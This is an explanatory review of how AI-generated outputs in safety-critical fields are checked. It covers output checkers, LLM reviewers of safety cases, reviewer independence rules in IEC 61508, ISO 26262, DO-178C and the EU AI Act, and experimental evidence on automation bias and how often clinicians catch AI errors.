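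In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for checking the output instead of qualifying the tool when AI produces plans, schedules, software code or designs. They doubt that anyone can establish the reliability of a large neural network by understanding its internal workings or by testing alone, so they prefer to rely on a separate checker that engineers have built and assured by conventional methods. It doesn't matter how the AI produced an output if the output passes the check.

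The checker can also help the AI improve its answer. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how a verification program might try to prove that generated code is correct. If the proof fails, the program can sometimes construct a counterexample, a specific case in which the code goes wrong. The language model receives the counterexample and tries again, as many times as necessary.

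A design can also be too unusual for the checker. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ, which a simulator built for ordinary aircraft might not handle. In other areas, such as strategy for real-world situations, there is no reliable method of analysis. A lay person is also unlikely to be able to verify an explanation of medical advice from an "AI doctor".

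Even a perfect checker verifies only what someone has asked it to verify. Suppose a model translates a requirement from English into a formal language, and a program confirms that the translation contains no contradictions. The translation could still have 500 milliseconds where the original has 50. To catch that error, someone has to compare the translation with the original requirement, which the model did not produce.

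### When something is missing from the list

Checking the output is the weakest substitute for qualifying the tool when the error is an omission. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) considers a humanoid robot that cares for elderly people at home. A model trained on general robotics literature might list mechanical failures and collisions but miss hazards specific to people with dementia, who may not react to a warning signal. An engineer could confirm that every hazard on the list is real and still approve a dangerously incomplete analysis.

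To verify that the list is complete, she would have to search for hazards herself, because nobody has a full list to compare it with before the robot is in use. Checking would then take about as much work as producing the list, and the exchange would lose its main advantage.

Siddique argues that the model's list also makes the reviewer's search for hazards worse in four ways. The list shapes what she counts as a hazard, draws her effort into verifying the listed items, and makes her doubt any hazard the model didn't mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also give her less time. Siddique calls the resulting loss a "competence shadow" and assumes that the four effects multiply together.

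In the paper's example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the model finds 65%. If she reviews the model's list, the expected share found is:

share found = 0.65 + 0.35 × *r* × 0.85

The model missed a share of 0.35, and *r* is the fraction of her normal ability that the reviewer keeps while reviewing. Siddique assumes framing leaves the reviewer 80% of that ability, verification leaves 30% of her effort for searching, self-doubt leads her to keep 70% of her new findings, and she has 60% of the usual time. Multiplying these gives an *r* of about 0.10. The reviewer then adds only three percentage points to the model's list, for a total of 68%, well below the 85% she would have found alone.

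This result is theoretical. Siddique states that the values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The result also depends heavily on them. If the engineer kept all her ability, the same formula would give 95%, and reviewing the model's list would beat working alone. The two approaches break even when *r* is about 0.67, so with these starting figures, reviewing does worse if she loses more than a third of her ability to find what the model missed. Only an experiment could show whether reviewers lose that much.

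A better model could compensate for a weak reviewer. At Siddique's value of *r*, the model would have to find about 84% of the hazards for the review arrangement to match the engineer working alone. The paper gives this threshold as 74%, but that does not match its formula.

Siddique compares reviewing the model's list with other ways of working. In the example, three analysts and the model reach 88% if they work separately and a lead analyst combines their findings. Comparing this with the 68% is somewhat unfair because that figure is for a single reviewer, but three reviewers would still reach only 73% under the same assumptions. One engineer who writes her own list first and then asks the model for gaps reaches 90%. This arrangement seems the most practical because it needs only one engineer, and she does her own search before seeing the model's answer.

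The formula also counts only the hazards found, so it leaves out one of the main benefits of review, which is correcting wrong entries. Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions (commands that could be dangerous in some situations) that ChatGPT-4 generated. A reviewer who fixed those entries would improve the analysis even if she added no hazards.

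A field experiment with 758 consultants that Siddique also cites makes the concern plausible. AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities, though the size of the effect may be different for safety engineers.

Siddique concludes that regulators should qualify the whole workflow, not only the tool. Two hazard tables can look identical even though an engineer reasoned through one and lightly edited a model's draft for the other. An assessor would need to ask who or what first drafted each part, and what the reviewer had seen before she started. Asking takes little effort and seems worthwhile even if the shadow is smaller than Siddique assumes.

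### Why a second source of information may not be enough

Bloomfield and Rushby accept human review as one possible safeguard but are wary of relying on it. They note that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely. People and AI systems also represent a situation differently, so a person may misjudge what the AI is doing. An explanation helps only if it addresses the reviewer's existing beliefs, including any mistaken ones.

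The Kegworth air crash of 1989 illustrates mistaken beliefs. A fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737-400, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew that cabin air came from the right engine in earlier 737s, so they shut that engine down. Several instruments correctly indicated a problem in the left engine, but the pilots kept to their first interpretation. The left engine then failed and 47 people died.

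The case shows that people can have independent evidence available and still fail to use it because of a first impression, although it involved no AI and the pilots were flying a damaged aircraft rather than reviewing a document. An engineer with the requirements open beside the model's tests could make the same kind of mistake. She would have a better chance of noticing a conflict if the procedure required her to write down the expected result before seeing the draft.

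### When a language model does the checking

Developers might hope to have another model do the review, partly because human review of safety evidence is laborious. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) write that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They add that human reviewers faced with so much material may focus on its presentation and neglect the argument.

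Yu and colleagues had four language models review four assurance cases, including one for a pump that delivers painkillers. Each model judged each case on four criteria, such as whether the argument was understandable and whether it had weaknesses. They used three styles of instruction and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

Some of the reviews were useful. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the pump's safety case offered no evidence for its claim about preventing overinfusion (giving too much of the drug). The case used the same label for a second claim, about giving too little, which did have evidence, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that both claims lacked support. All four models missed some unfinished claims and some duplicated labels, and they wrongly criticised evidence in outside documents they had not received.

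The models' ratings agreed about as often as they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A company could therefore get a different verdict by choosing a different model as the reviewer, though the low agreement doesn't show which model was wrong.

The researchers could not calculate a detection rate because they had no complete list of the faults in each case. One researcher rated all the reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones may do better. Yu and colleagues conclude that language models can help human reviewers but can't yet replace them.

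Under the standards, even a better model that checks tests or safety cases is a tool that could fail to detect an error. If nobody verifies its reviews, the developer has to produce evidence that the reviewing model works, instead of qualifying the original model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a second, different AI system can provide only modest assurance, because that assurance depends on assuming that the two systems fail independently.

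### Standards for AI tools are still in draft

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), separates AI that runs inside a safety system from AI that developers use only while building one, such as an offline support tool. The model that drafts brake tests belongs in the second group.

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. The report suggests that deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, which supports Charrier's doubts about qualifying them. None of the report's categories depends on whether a person verifies the output, so a company can't determine from the classification alone how much evidence it can replace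 with review.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, an unfinished technical specification, is meant to set requirements. Part 1 will cover AI used to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. In June, slides from a workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), still listed TS 22440 as a draft and highlighted its appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

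BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so carmakers have little to use for now. ELISA lists a new aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, for publication at the end of 2026.

Siddique objects that the draft appendix in TS 22440 treats an AI tool's output as either correct or incorrect and focuses on whether people can catch the errors. That approach works for the brake test with the wrong number of milliseconds, but less well for the care robot's hazard list, because every entry could be correct.

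## Who may review, and how independent they must be

Rules about reviewers cover two jobs. Functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508 regulate design reviewers, who examine a product's design and the evidence for it, mostly before anyone uses the product. Rules on AI oversight regulate output reviewers, who check or supervise what the system produces once it is in use. For an insulin pump with an AI model that proposes each dose, a design reviewer reads the hazard analysis and the test results, while an output reviewer, probably a doctor, decides whether a patient should take tonight's dose.

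A pump can meet one set of rules but not the other. The company might hire an outside assessor who spends months on the design, while a hospital gives a doctor with no training on the pump ten seconds to decide on each dose. Or the hospital might train its doctors well, while the engineer who wrote the pump's software assesses its safety himself and misses a fault in the blood sugar sensor. The doctors would then approve doses that look reasonable given a false reading.

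### IEC 61508: a person, a department or an organisation

Independence is the degree to which a reviewer is separate from the people or system whose work she reviews. IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone judges from the evidence whether a safety system is safe enough. The assessor can be an independent person, department or organisation. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, define these terms for a US government report that adapts the standard to mining machines:

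- An independent person has no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it, but she may sit at the next desk.
- An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for the work.
- An independent organisation, which they call a third party, has separate management and other resources. It can be a division or subsidiary of the same company.

The required separation grows with the safety integrity level (SIL), which reflects how reliable a safety function has to be. The mining report ties each level to the injury that a failure could cause:

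| Level | Possible injury | Recommended assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Needs non-emergency treatment | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Serious, needs emergency treatment | Independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | Life-threatening | Independent department or third party |

IEC 61508 itself has a fourth level, which requires an independent organisation. A separate table covers work on the system as a whole, such as the hazard analysis. In that table, the minimum independence depends directly on the severity of the possible harm, from an independent person for minor injuries to an independent organisation where very many people could die.

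At the middle levels, the company has some choice. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the 2010 table, in which the more independent option can be more appropriate depending on the organisation and other factors. Sammarco and Fries list such factors, including a complex or novel design, new technology, little experience with similar designs and no service history. Most of these factors would apply to a pump with a newly trained neural network, so its maker would struggle to justify the less independent option.

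Each degree of independence addresses a different problem. A close colleague can notice a mistake that the author has repeatedly missed, but may keep quiet if they share a manager who has promised to have a pump ready by Friday. An assessor from another department doesn't answer to that manager, but still works for a company that wants to sell the pump. An outside organisation has less at stake in the sale, although the company usually pays its fee.

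Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required for functional*, which draws on the IEC's answers to common questions, explains that some companies may have to look outside their own staff even for an independent person. Others can use an internal safety unit as the independent organisation if it has separate management and resources. Such a unit still belongs to a company that profits from the sale, so it protects less against commercial pressure than an outside firm would.

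An assessor's independence does little good if the company can ignore her. Under the mining recommendations, she chooses verification tests and watches them, and she can accept the system, accept it with qualifications or reject it. She also lists evidence that is missing, insufficient or inappropriate, and the supplier must resolve every item she raises. The report highly recommends repeating the assessment every year at SIL 2 and every six months at SIL 3.

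### ISO 26262: levels I0 to I3

Carmakers use a scale of independence that depends more on who reports to whom. ISO 26262 applies it to three kinds of check, which 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* describes. Reviewers examine key documents such as the hazard analysis and the safety case, auditors examine the development process, and assessors judge whether the design achieves safety. The document review and the audit mainly check compliance with the standard, so a team could pass both with a safety measure that doesn't work well, which the assessment is supposed to catch.

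The level of independence depends on the check and on how dangerous a failure would be:

- **I0:** the company should carry out the check, and if it does, someone other than the author has to do it.
- **I1:** the company must carry out the check, and someone other than the author has to do it.
- **I2:** the reviewer must come from a different team and have a different direct manager.
- **I3:** the reviewer must come from a different department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority to release the product.

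Moving from I0 to I1 makes the check compulsory but doesn't change who may do it. At I2, the reviewer can't have the same manager as the person whose work is being checked. At I3, the reviewer must also be independent of whoever decides that the product is ready, which matters most when a launch is late. The automatic brakes whose tests a language model drafted are at ASIL D, so their functional safety assessment would have to meet I3. An engineer from another team could not do the assessment if her department also decided when the brakes went into production.

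### DO-178C: counting the objectives that need independence

In aviation, DO-178C attaches independence to individual objectives, such as checking that the code meets its requirements. The number depends on the software level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for testing aircraft software, gives these totals:

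| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Other published counts of the objectives requiring independence are three lower at each level from A to D (30, 18, 5 and 2), so the figures need checking against the standard. On either count, independence applies to more than 40% of the objectives at level A and to far fewer at level C. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, EASA tells applicants who use the standard to satisfy all the objectives for their software's level, including those that require independence.

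The aviation standard requires less organisational distance than I2 or I3. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* summarises the official explanation that verification is independent if someone other than the developer does it. The reviewer doesn't need a different employer or reporting line, and a tool can replace the reviewer if it does an equivalent job. LDRA sells such tools. A company that relies on one without checking its output would normally have to qualify it.

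This rule is meant to stop one misreading from affecting both the software and its verification. If a programmer reads "50 milliseconds" as "500" and also writes the test, the faulty software will pass. The standard therefore requires someone else to write the tests based on low-level requirements, the detailed ones that programmers code from. The programmer may write the tests for high-level requirements, because several people usually work on those.

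A company that had one language model write both the code and the low-level tests would run the same risk, even if a different engineer assigned each task, because the model could misread the requirement the same way twice. An engineer who compares the tests with the original requirement would restore the separation.

The rule does little about pressure from managers, since a programmer and a tester can report to the same one. DO-178C deals with this partly through quality assurance, the staff who check that a project follows its plans. Their independence includes the authority to make sure that the developers correct what is wrong.

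### What the standards require by way of competence

The functional-safety standards specify reviewers' independence far more precisely than their competence. IEC 61508 requires people with safety duties to have training, knowledge, experience and qualifications that suit those duties, and ISO 26262 has a similar requirement. Neither prescribes a degree, an examination or a number of years in the job, so the company decides what is suitable and must be able to justify its decision.

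For AI, competence and independence can conflict. The people who best understand why the pump's model proposes a certain dose are probably the ones who trained it, and they are the least independent. An outside assessor with twenty years' experience of conventional pumps would be independent, but she might not know to ask whether the training data included pregnant patients. A company may need two people to meet both requirements, such as the outside assessor and a machine-learning specialist from a different department.

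### Output reviewers: competence, training, authority and support

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as the hospital with the insulin pumps, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It will apply from the same dates as Article 14.

The four conditions cover different ways a reviewer can fail. A doctor who knows nothing about diabetes lacks competence. A diabetes specialist who has never seen the pump's screen lacks training, and a nurse who notices a wrong dose but needs a consultant's permission to change it lacks authority. The Act doesn't define support, but a doctor who has to approve 300 doses alone in a morning could reasonably argue that she lacks it.

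"Necessary" is also undefined, so a lot depends on what the provider tells the deployer. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) expects the forthcoming European standard to cover what providers put in their instructions for use, including the competence the deployer's staff need. An instruction that "a clinician should review each dose" would leave the hospital to work out which clinicians are suitable. "A doctor or nurse with diabetes training who has passed the pump course" would help the hospital more, and an inspector could check it.

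Article 26(2) doesn't require independence. The doctor who chose the pump and uses it every day can also oversee it. This makes sense for checking a dose, since she knows the patient, but it is a weakness if the hospital also relies on her to notice that the pump is performing badly overall. Baum and Laux had the same worry about people who judge a process they work in.

### Two people for a remote biometric match

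The AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), two people must separately confirm a match, and both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's consolidated text. If a casino's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned gamblers, two trained members of staff would each have to compare the images before anyone asked the visitor to leave. The rule doesn't cover a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

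A second reviewer helps only if she judges independently. If she sees that a senior colleague has already clicked "confirmed", she may agree without looking closely. The Act requires separate verification but doesn't explain what that involves. The simplest safeguard would be to hide the first reviewer's answer until she has given hers.

The two-person requirement has wide exceptions. It doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Because a law has to provide for the exemption, police in one country might need two confirmations while police across the border need none. A false match can also do the most damage in these uses, for example by leading to a wrongful arrest. The general duties in Article 14 still apply to these systems.

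### The European draft standard and its number

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard that could define "necessary" and "effective". Its current number is prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. The Spanish supervisor in December 2025 and VDE in February 2026 called it EN 18229-1, because the project used to have a different structure.

The Serbian standards body ISS still lists the earlier Part 1, which covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. In March 2026, ISS registered a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 1 covered only logging. Part 3 now covers only human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 August 2026 as the draft's German publication date and 7 October as the end of the comment period.

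Companies can follow the draft now, but they will gain a legal benefit from doing so only if the EU's Official Journal lists the standard. The European Commission explains that authorities presume a product that complies with a listed standard meets the matching legal requirements. An authority that disagreed would have to prove its case.

DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft, but the free table of contents lists clauses on reaction time, overload and conflict, testing for automation bias, and cases where a person can't technically intervene in real time. It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these headings is for approving each output in advance, which fits the view that Article 14 is mainly about people on the loop.

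Advance approval appears in the part on biometric identification, which has a clause on using technical means to prevent the release of unreviewed matches. That part also has the only headings on how independent and how competent reviewers must be. The headings for other high-risk systems include ones on training material and a review of oversight assignments.

The draft may also help a hospital less than its title suggests. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as applicable to any sector but written primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The main reader would be the insulin pump's maker, and the hospital would depend on what the maker passed on.

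ISO and IEC are also drafting international guidance, ISO/IEC 42105. The draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is for organisations of all types and covers an AI system's whole life. A twelve-week vote on it began on 24 November 2025. As guidance, it will recommend practices rather than require them, so a hospital couldn't breach it as it could breach Article 26.

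### How the Spanish supervisor reads the law

While the standards are unfinished, Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a guideline that covers Article 14 paragraph by paragraph (AESIA, 2025). It isn't legally binding, and the agency plans to update it as the standards develop. Its two running examples are a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes how much public aid a family should receive.

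For the pump, the guideline recommends that a doctor validate or adjust each proposed dose before the patient takes it. Doctors need an explanation in medical language, technicians a technical one, and patients a plain one. The system should record the dose it proposed and the dose the doctor chose, and someone must be able to switch it off immediately. Staff should receive training and then an evaluation of how well they understood it, with special attention whenever the software or its data change.

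The most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode. In a test environment, the pump deliberately proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it as wrong and give the correct dose. The hospital can run these tests before it introduces the pump and again during training. AESIA confines them to test environments because a deliberate error in real use could reach a patient. This restriction is sensible, but doctors who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they do on a ward.

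Spain's AESIA goes further than the wording of Article 14. It says high-risk uses usually need a person to validate each action, and it doesn't particularly recommend fully automated action that someone can reverse afterwards. The European draft's three categories suggest a looser approach. AESIA's position is easy to defend for insulin, because nobody can take back a dose once it has been delivered.

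The guideline is weaker on workload. AESIA acknowledges that checking every action is often impossible at high volumes, yet recommends it for high-risk uses even then. If a doctor had to approve four doses a day for each of 200 patients, at 30 seconds a dose, she would spend six hours and 40 minutes a day on it. AESIA doesn't say how many doses a doctor can reasonably check, or how many forced errors she must catch before she is fit to do so.

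### The two kinds of reviewer compared

| | Design reviewers | Output reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Must suit the duties, and the company decides what is suitable | "Necessary" competence and training under Article 26(2). AESIA recommends an evaluation after training |
| Independence | Graded by risk in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, and by objective in DO-178C | No general requirement. Two people must confirm biometric matches separately |
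| Authority | The assessor can reject the system, and quality assurance staff can insist on corrections | Must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system |
| Time | Assessments at set stages, with no minimum number of hours | No minimum time for each output |
| Number of reviewers | No general minimum, though separate checks may need different people | At least two for remote biometric matches, with exceptions. Otherwise no set number |

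The lack of a general independence rule for output reviewers is partly reasonable, because a doctor reviewing an AI's proposal isn't defending her own work. But she may feel pressure to approve it if her department bought the pumps to save time or her manager measures how quickly she clears the queue. ISO 26262's level I2 was designed for similar pressure on engineers, but the AI Act has no equivalent for doctors.

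### No minimum detection rate or review time

The AI Act, the three functional-safety standards and the Spanish guideline set no minimum detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer must catch) and no minimum review time. The public information about prEN 18229-3 and ISO/IEC 42105 includes no such figures, although the clause on reaction time in prEN 18229-3 could contain one.

Engineers in the same field set numerical failure limits for equipment. Rapita Systems gives a maximum rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for aircraft systems. The contents list of IEC 61508 includes two tables of target failure measures for safety functions. A company therefore has a target for how often a safety function may fail, but not for how often the person checking it may miss something.

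There are good reasons to leave such numbers out of a general law. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors might be good enough for a system that proposes family aid, if an official can correct an underpayment next month. For a system that proposes insulin doses, the missed 5% might include a tenfold overdose. A fixed minimum review time would be even less suitable. Thirty seconds is more than a doctor needs for a routine dose in a stable patient, but too little for a patient who has just started steroids. A doctor in a hurry could also open the screen and simply wait for the time to pass.

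People can also game numerical targets. A hospital that had to show 95% detection could plant errors so obvious that everyone caught them. Inspectors would have to check how the hospital chose the errors as well as its score.

Without a number, such as a minimum review time, it is hard to verify compliance with an oversight requirement. A hospital that allows ten seconds to review each dose and one that allows two minutes can both say that competent, trained people oversee their pumps. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) noted that standards to guide compliance testing were still in development. If the finished standards contain neither a figure nor a method for setting one, inspectors may have little to examine except job descriptions and training certificates.

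The variety of uses is a good reason not to set a single number for all of them, but a standard could still require different numbers for different uses. IEC 61508 covers machines as different as mining equipment and chemical plants by setting stricter targets where the risk is greater. An oversight standard could do the same. The pump's maker would set a minimum detection rate for dangerous doses and justify it by the harm those doses could cause, and the hospital would use forced errors to check that its doctors meet that rate. Review time could then stay flexible, as long as the hospital tested doctors at their normal working pace.

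Anyone who asked in 2026 for a detection rate in the European standard, prEN 18229-3, may have to wait a long time. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) describes a temporary shortcut that the two bodies have adopted for delayed AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use the shortcut for prEN 18229-3, the request could not affect the standard before its second edition.

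## How many errors reviewers catch

Laws and standards set no minimum detection rate, but researchers have measured how often people notice that an AI system is wrong, mostly in experiments with doctors. Doctors overcame between about a fifth and about two thirds of the AI's errors, depending on the task and the doctor. Reviewers also introduce their own errors, so the detection rate alone doesn't show how much a review helps.

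### The arithmetic of review

The residual error rate is the share of outputs that are still wrong after review. It depends on three quantities:

- *e* is the model's error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before review.
- *d* is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches (and, for simplicity, corrects properly).
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, for example by deleting a true statement.

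residual error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors the reviewer misses, and the second counts those she adds. Suppose a hospital's model drafts 10,000 discharge sheets and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. The doctors fix 70% of the wrong sheets, missing 60, and introduce errors into 0.5% of the 9,800 correct ones, spoiling 49. Patients therefore take home 109 wrong sheets. Review has cut the error rate from 2% to about 1.1%, and the doctors introduced nearly half of the remaining errors.

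If the model improves and the doctors don't, review can add more errors than it removes. With a model that gets only 0.5% of sheets wrong, the same doctors would miss 15 of the 50 wrong sheets and spoil about 50 correct ones, leaving about 65 wrong sheets instead of 50. Review adds errors overall when the model's error rate is below *f*/(*d* + *f*), about 0.7% here, where *d* is the share of wrong sheets the doctors correct and *f* is the share of correct sheets they spoil.

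But the formula weights all errors equally. Leaving out the instruction to stop atenolol is much worse than deleting a clinic's opening hours. A hospital might reasonably keep reviewing a very accurate model's output if its doctors catch the dangerous errors and spoil only trivial details. It would do better to run the calculation separately for errors that could injure someone.

### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

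If two doctors each miss 30% of errors independently, they will both miss 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). This is why the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches is appealing. But the second doctor can also introduce errors into correct sheets. Applying the formula again to the 1.1% error rate left after the first doctor's review gives a residual error rate of about 0.8%.

Two doctors are unlikely to miss errors independently. Suppose half the errors are obvious and each doctor misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each misses 50%. Each doctor misses 30% overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 9% of errors. But even if their misses are independent within each type, both miss 1% of the obvious errors and 25% of the subtle ones, which averages 13%. In the worst case, both doctors lack the same piece of information and miss the same 30%, so the second doctor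 catches no additional errors.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a general equation for a model that makes errors and a checker that misses them. The same mathematics applies to two reviewers:

share missed by both = (first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when errors that are hard for one reviewer to catch tend to be hard for the other. In the example, it is 4 percentage points, the difference between 13% and 9%.

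Software engineers have seen this effect for decades. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem also cites a 2026 preprint in which a majority vote among programs from five AI models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

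To make a second check useful, a hospital should therefore give the second reviewer different information from the first. A pharmacist who compares the sheet with the patient's medicines before and after admission is more likely than another doctor reading the same draft to catch the atenolol error.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

In a randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee MRI scans, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, with 14 days between the rounds. The AI's diagnoses raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%.

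The published counts cover 8,000 readings with AI help and show how the clinicians responded to right and wrong advice:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 90.3% | 6.1% |
| Clinician wrong | 0.6% | 3.0% |

The AI was wrong in 9.1% of readings, and the clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in about 67% of those. When the AI was right, they gave a wrong diagnosis about 0.7% of the time. Putting these values into the formula gives a residual error rate of 3.6%, less than half the AI's own error rate.

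The clinicians made 290 errors with AI help. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the AI was wrong and the clinician had given the right answer without it. The researchers attributed all 132 to automation bias, which is probably too many, because people also change their answers between sessions for other reasons. In about 64 readings, for example, clinicians moved from a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI was wrong. A fairer measure is their accuracy on the scans the AI misread, which was about 77% without its advice and 67% with it.

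In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, so a hospital that surveyed its doctors about automation bias might conclude that they were not affected by it.

Radiologists did much worse in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

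| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more often than the right one after a wrong suggestion. The results may differ from the knee study's partly because the tasks differed, since people can more easily persuade themselves of a degree of suspicion than of a torn ligament. The knee clinicians also saw how confident the AI was, and the researchers had warned them not to rely on it completely. Neither experiment took place in a clinic, but trials in breast-screening programmes have since tested AI on real patients.

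Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to half of the physicians. These physicians scored an average of 73.3% for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

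That average includes three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the planted errors didn't affect those cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here because the researchers wrote the errors and were testing the physicians.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect support made them less accurate than they were without AI.

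### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. Wilson and colleagues report that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance on decisions and improved it on creative tasks. Where the AI was better than the people, the two together did worse than the AI alone, but people who were better than the AI tended to gain from its help.

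This comparison is demanding because a doctor with AI help can do worse than the AI and still do much better than the doctor alone. The doctor alone may be the relevant baseline if nobody would let the AI decide. The average also doesn't apply to every case. In the knee study, clinicians with AI reached 96.4%, compared with 87.2% for the clinicians alone and about 91% for the AI alone.

Research since then hasn't settled when the combination works. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) still describes the results as mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which GPT-4 performed well alone, but access to it did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning. A later trial found a modest improvement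 in how physicians managed patients' care.

People can also trust an AI too little. In one experiment, radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions compared with their own judgement. A reviewer who does this will reject correct outputs, which raises *f*. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore help them catch more errors but also lead them to reject more correct outputs.

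### Why reviewers miss errors

Rare errors are hard to catch because the reviewer gets used to finding nothing. A doctor who checks 30 discharge sheets a day will see a wrong one about every other day if the model gets 2% wrong, but only about once a month if it gets 0.1% wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that repeated good experiences increase people's reliance on a system faster than its reliability warrants, and that serious failures may be too rare to correct this.

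The experiments are weak evidence of how often reviewers catch errors this rare. The share of wrong advice was 9% in the knee study, 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment and 50% for the Pakistani physicians who received planted errors. Someone who sees that many errors has more reason to stay alert than a doctor on an ordinary ward, so detection rates in practice could be lower.

Time also affects how many errors reviewers catch, because checking takes effort that AI is supposed to save. In the knee study, clinicians without specialist training spent 16.1 seconds on each scan without AI and 8.9 seconds with it, although nobody had told them to hurry. But time can't be the whole explanation, because the Pakistani physicians had 75 minutes for six cases and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

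How many errors reviewers catch may depend as much on how hard the output is to check as on how much time they have. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to corroborate. A doctor can check a dose against the prescription in a few seconds, but checking a doubtful diagnosis may take an hour with the notes. A blind person who asks an app to describe a street may have no practical way to check the answer.

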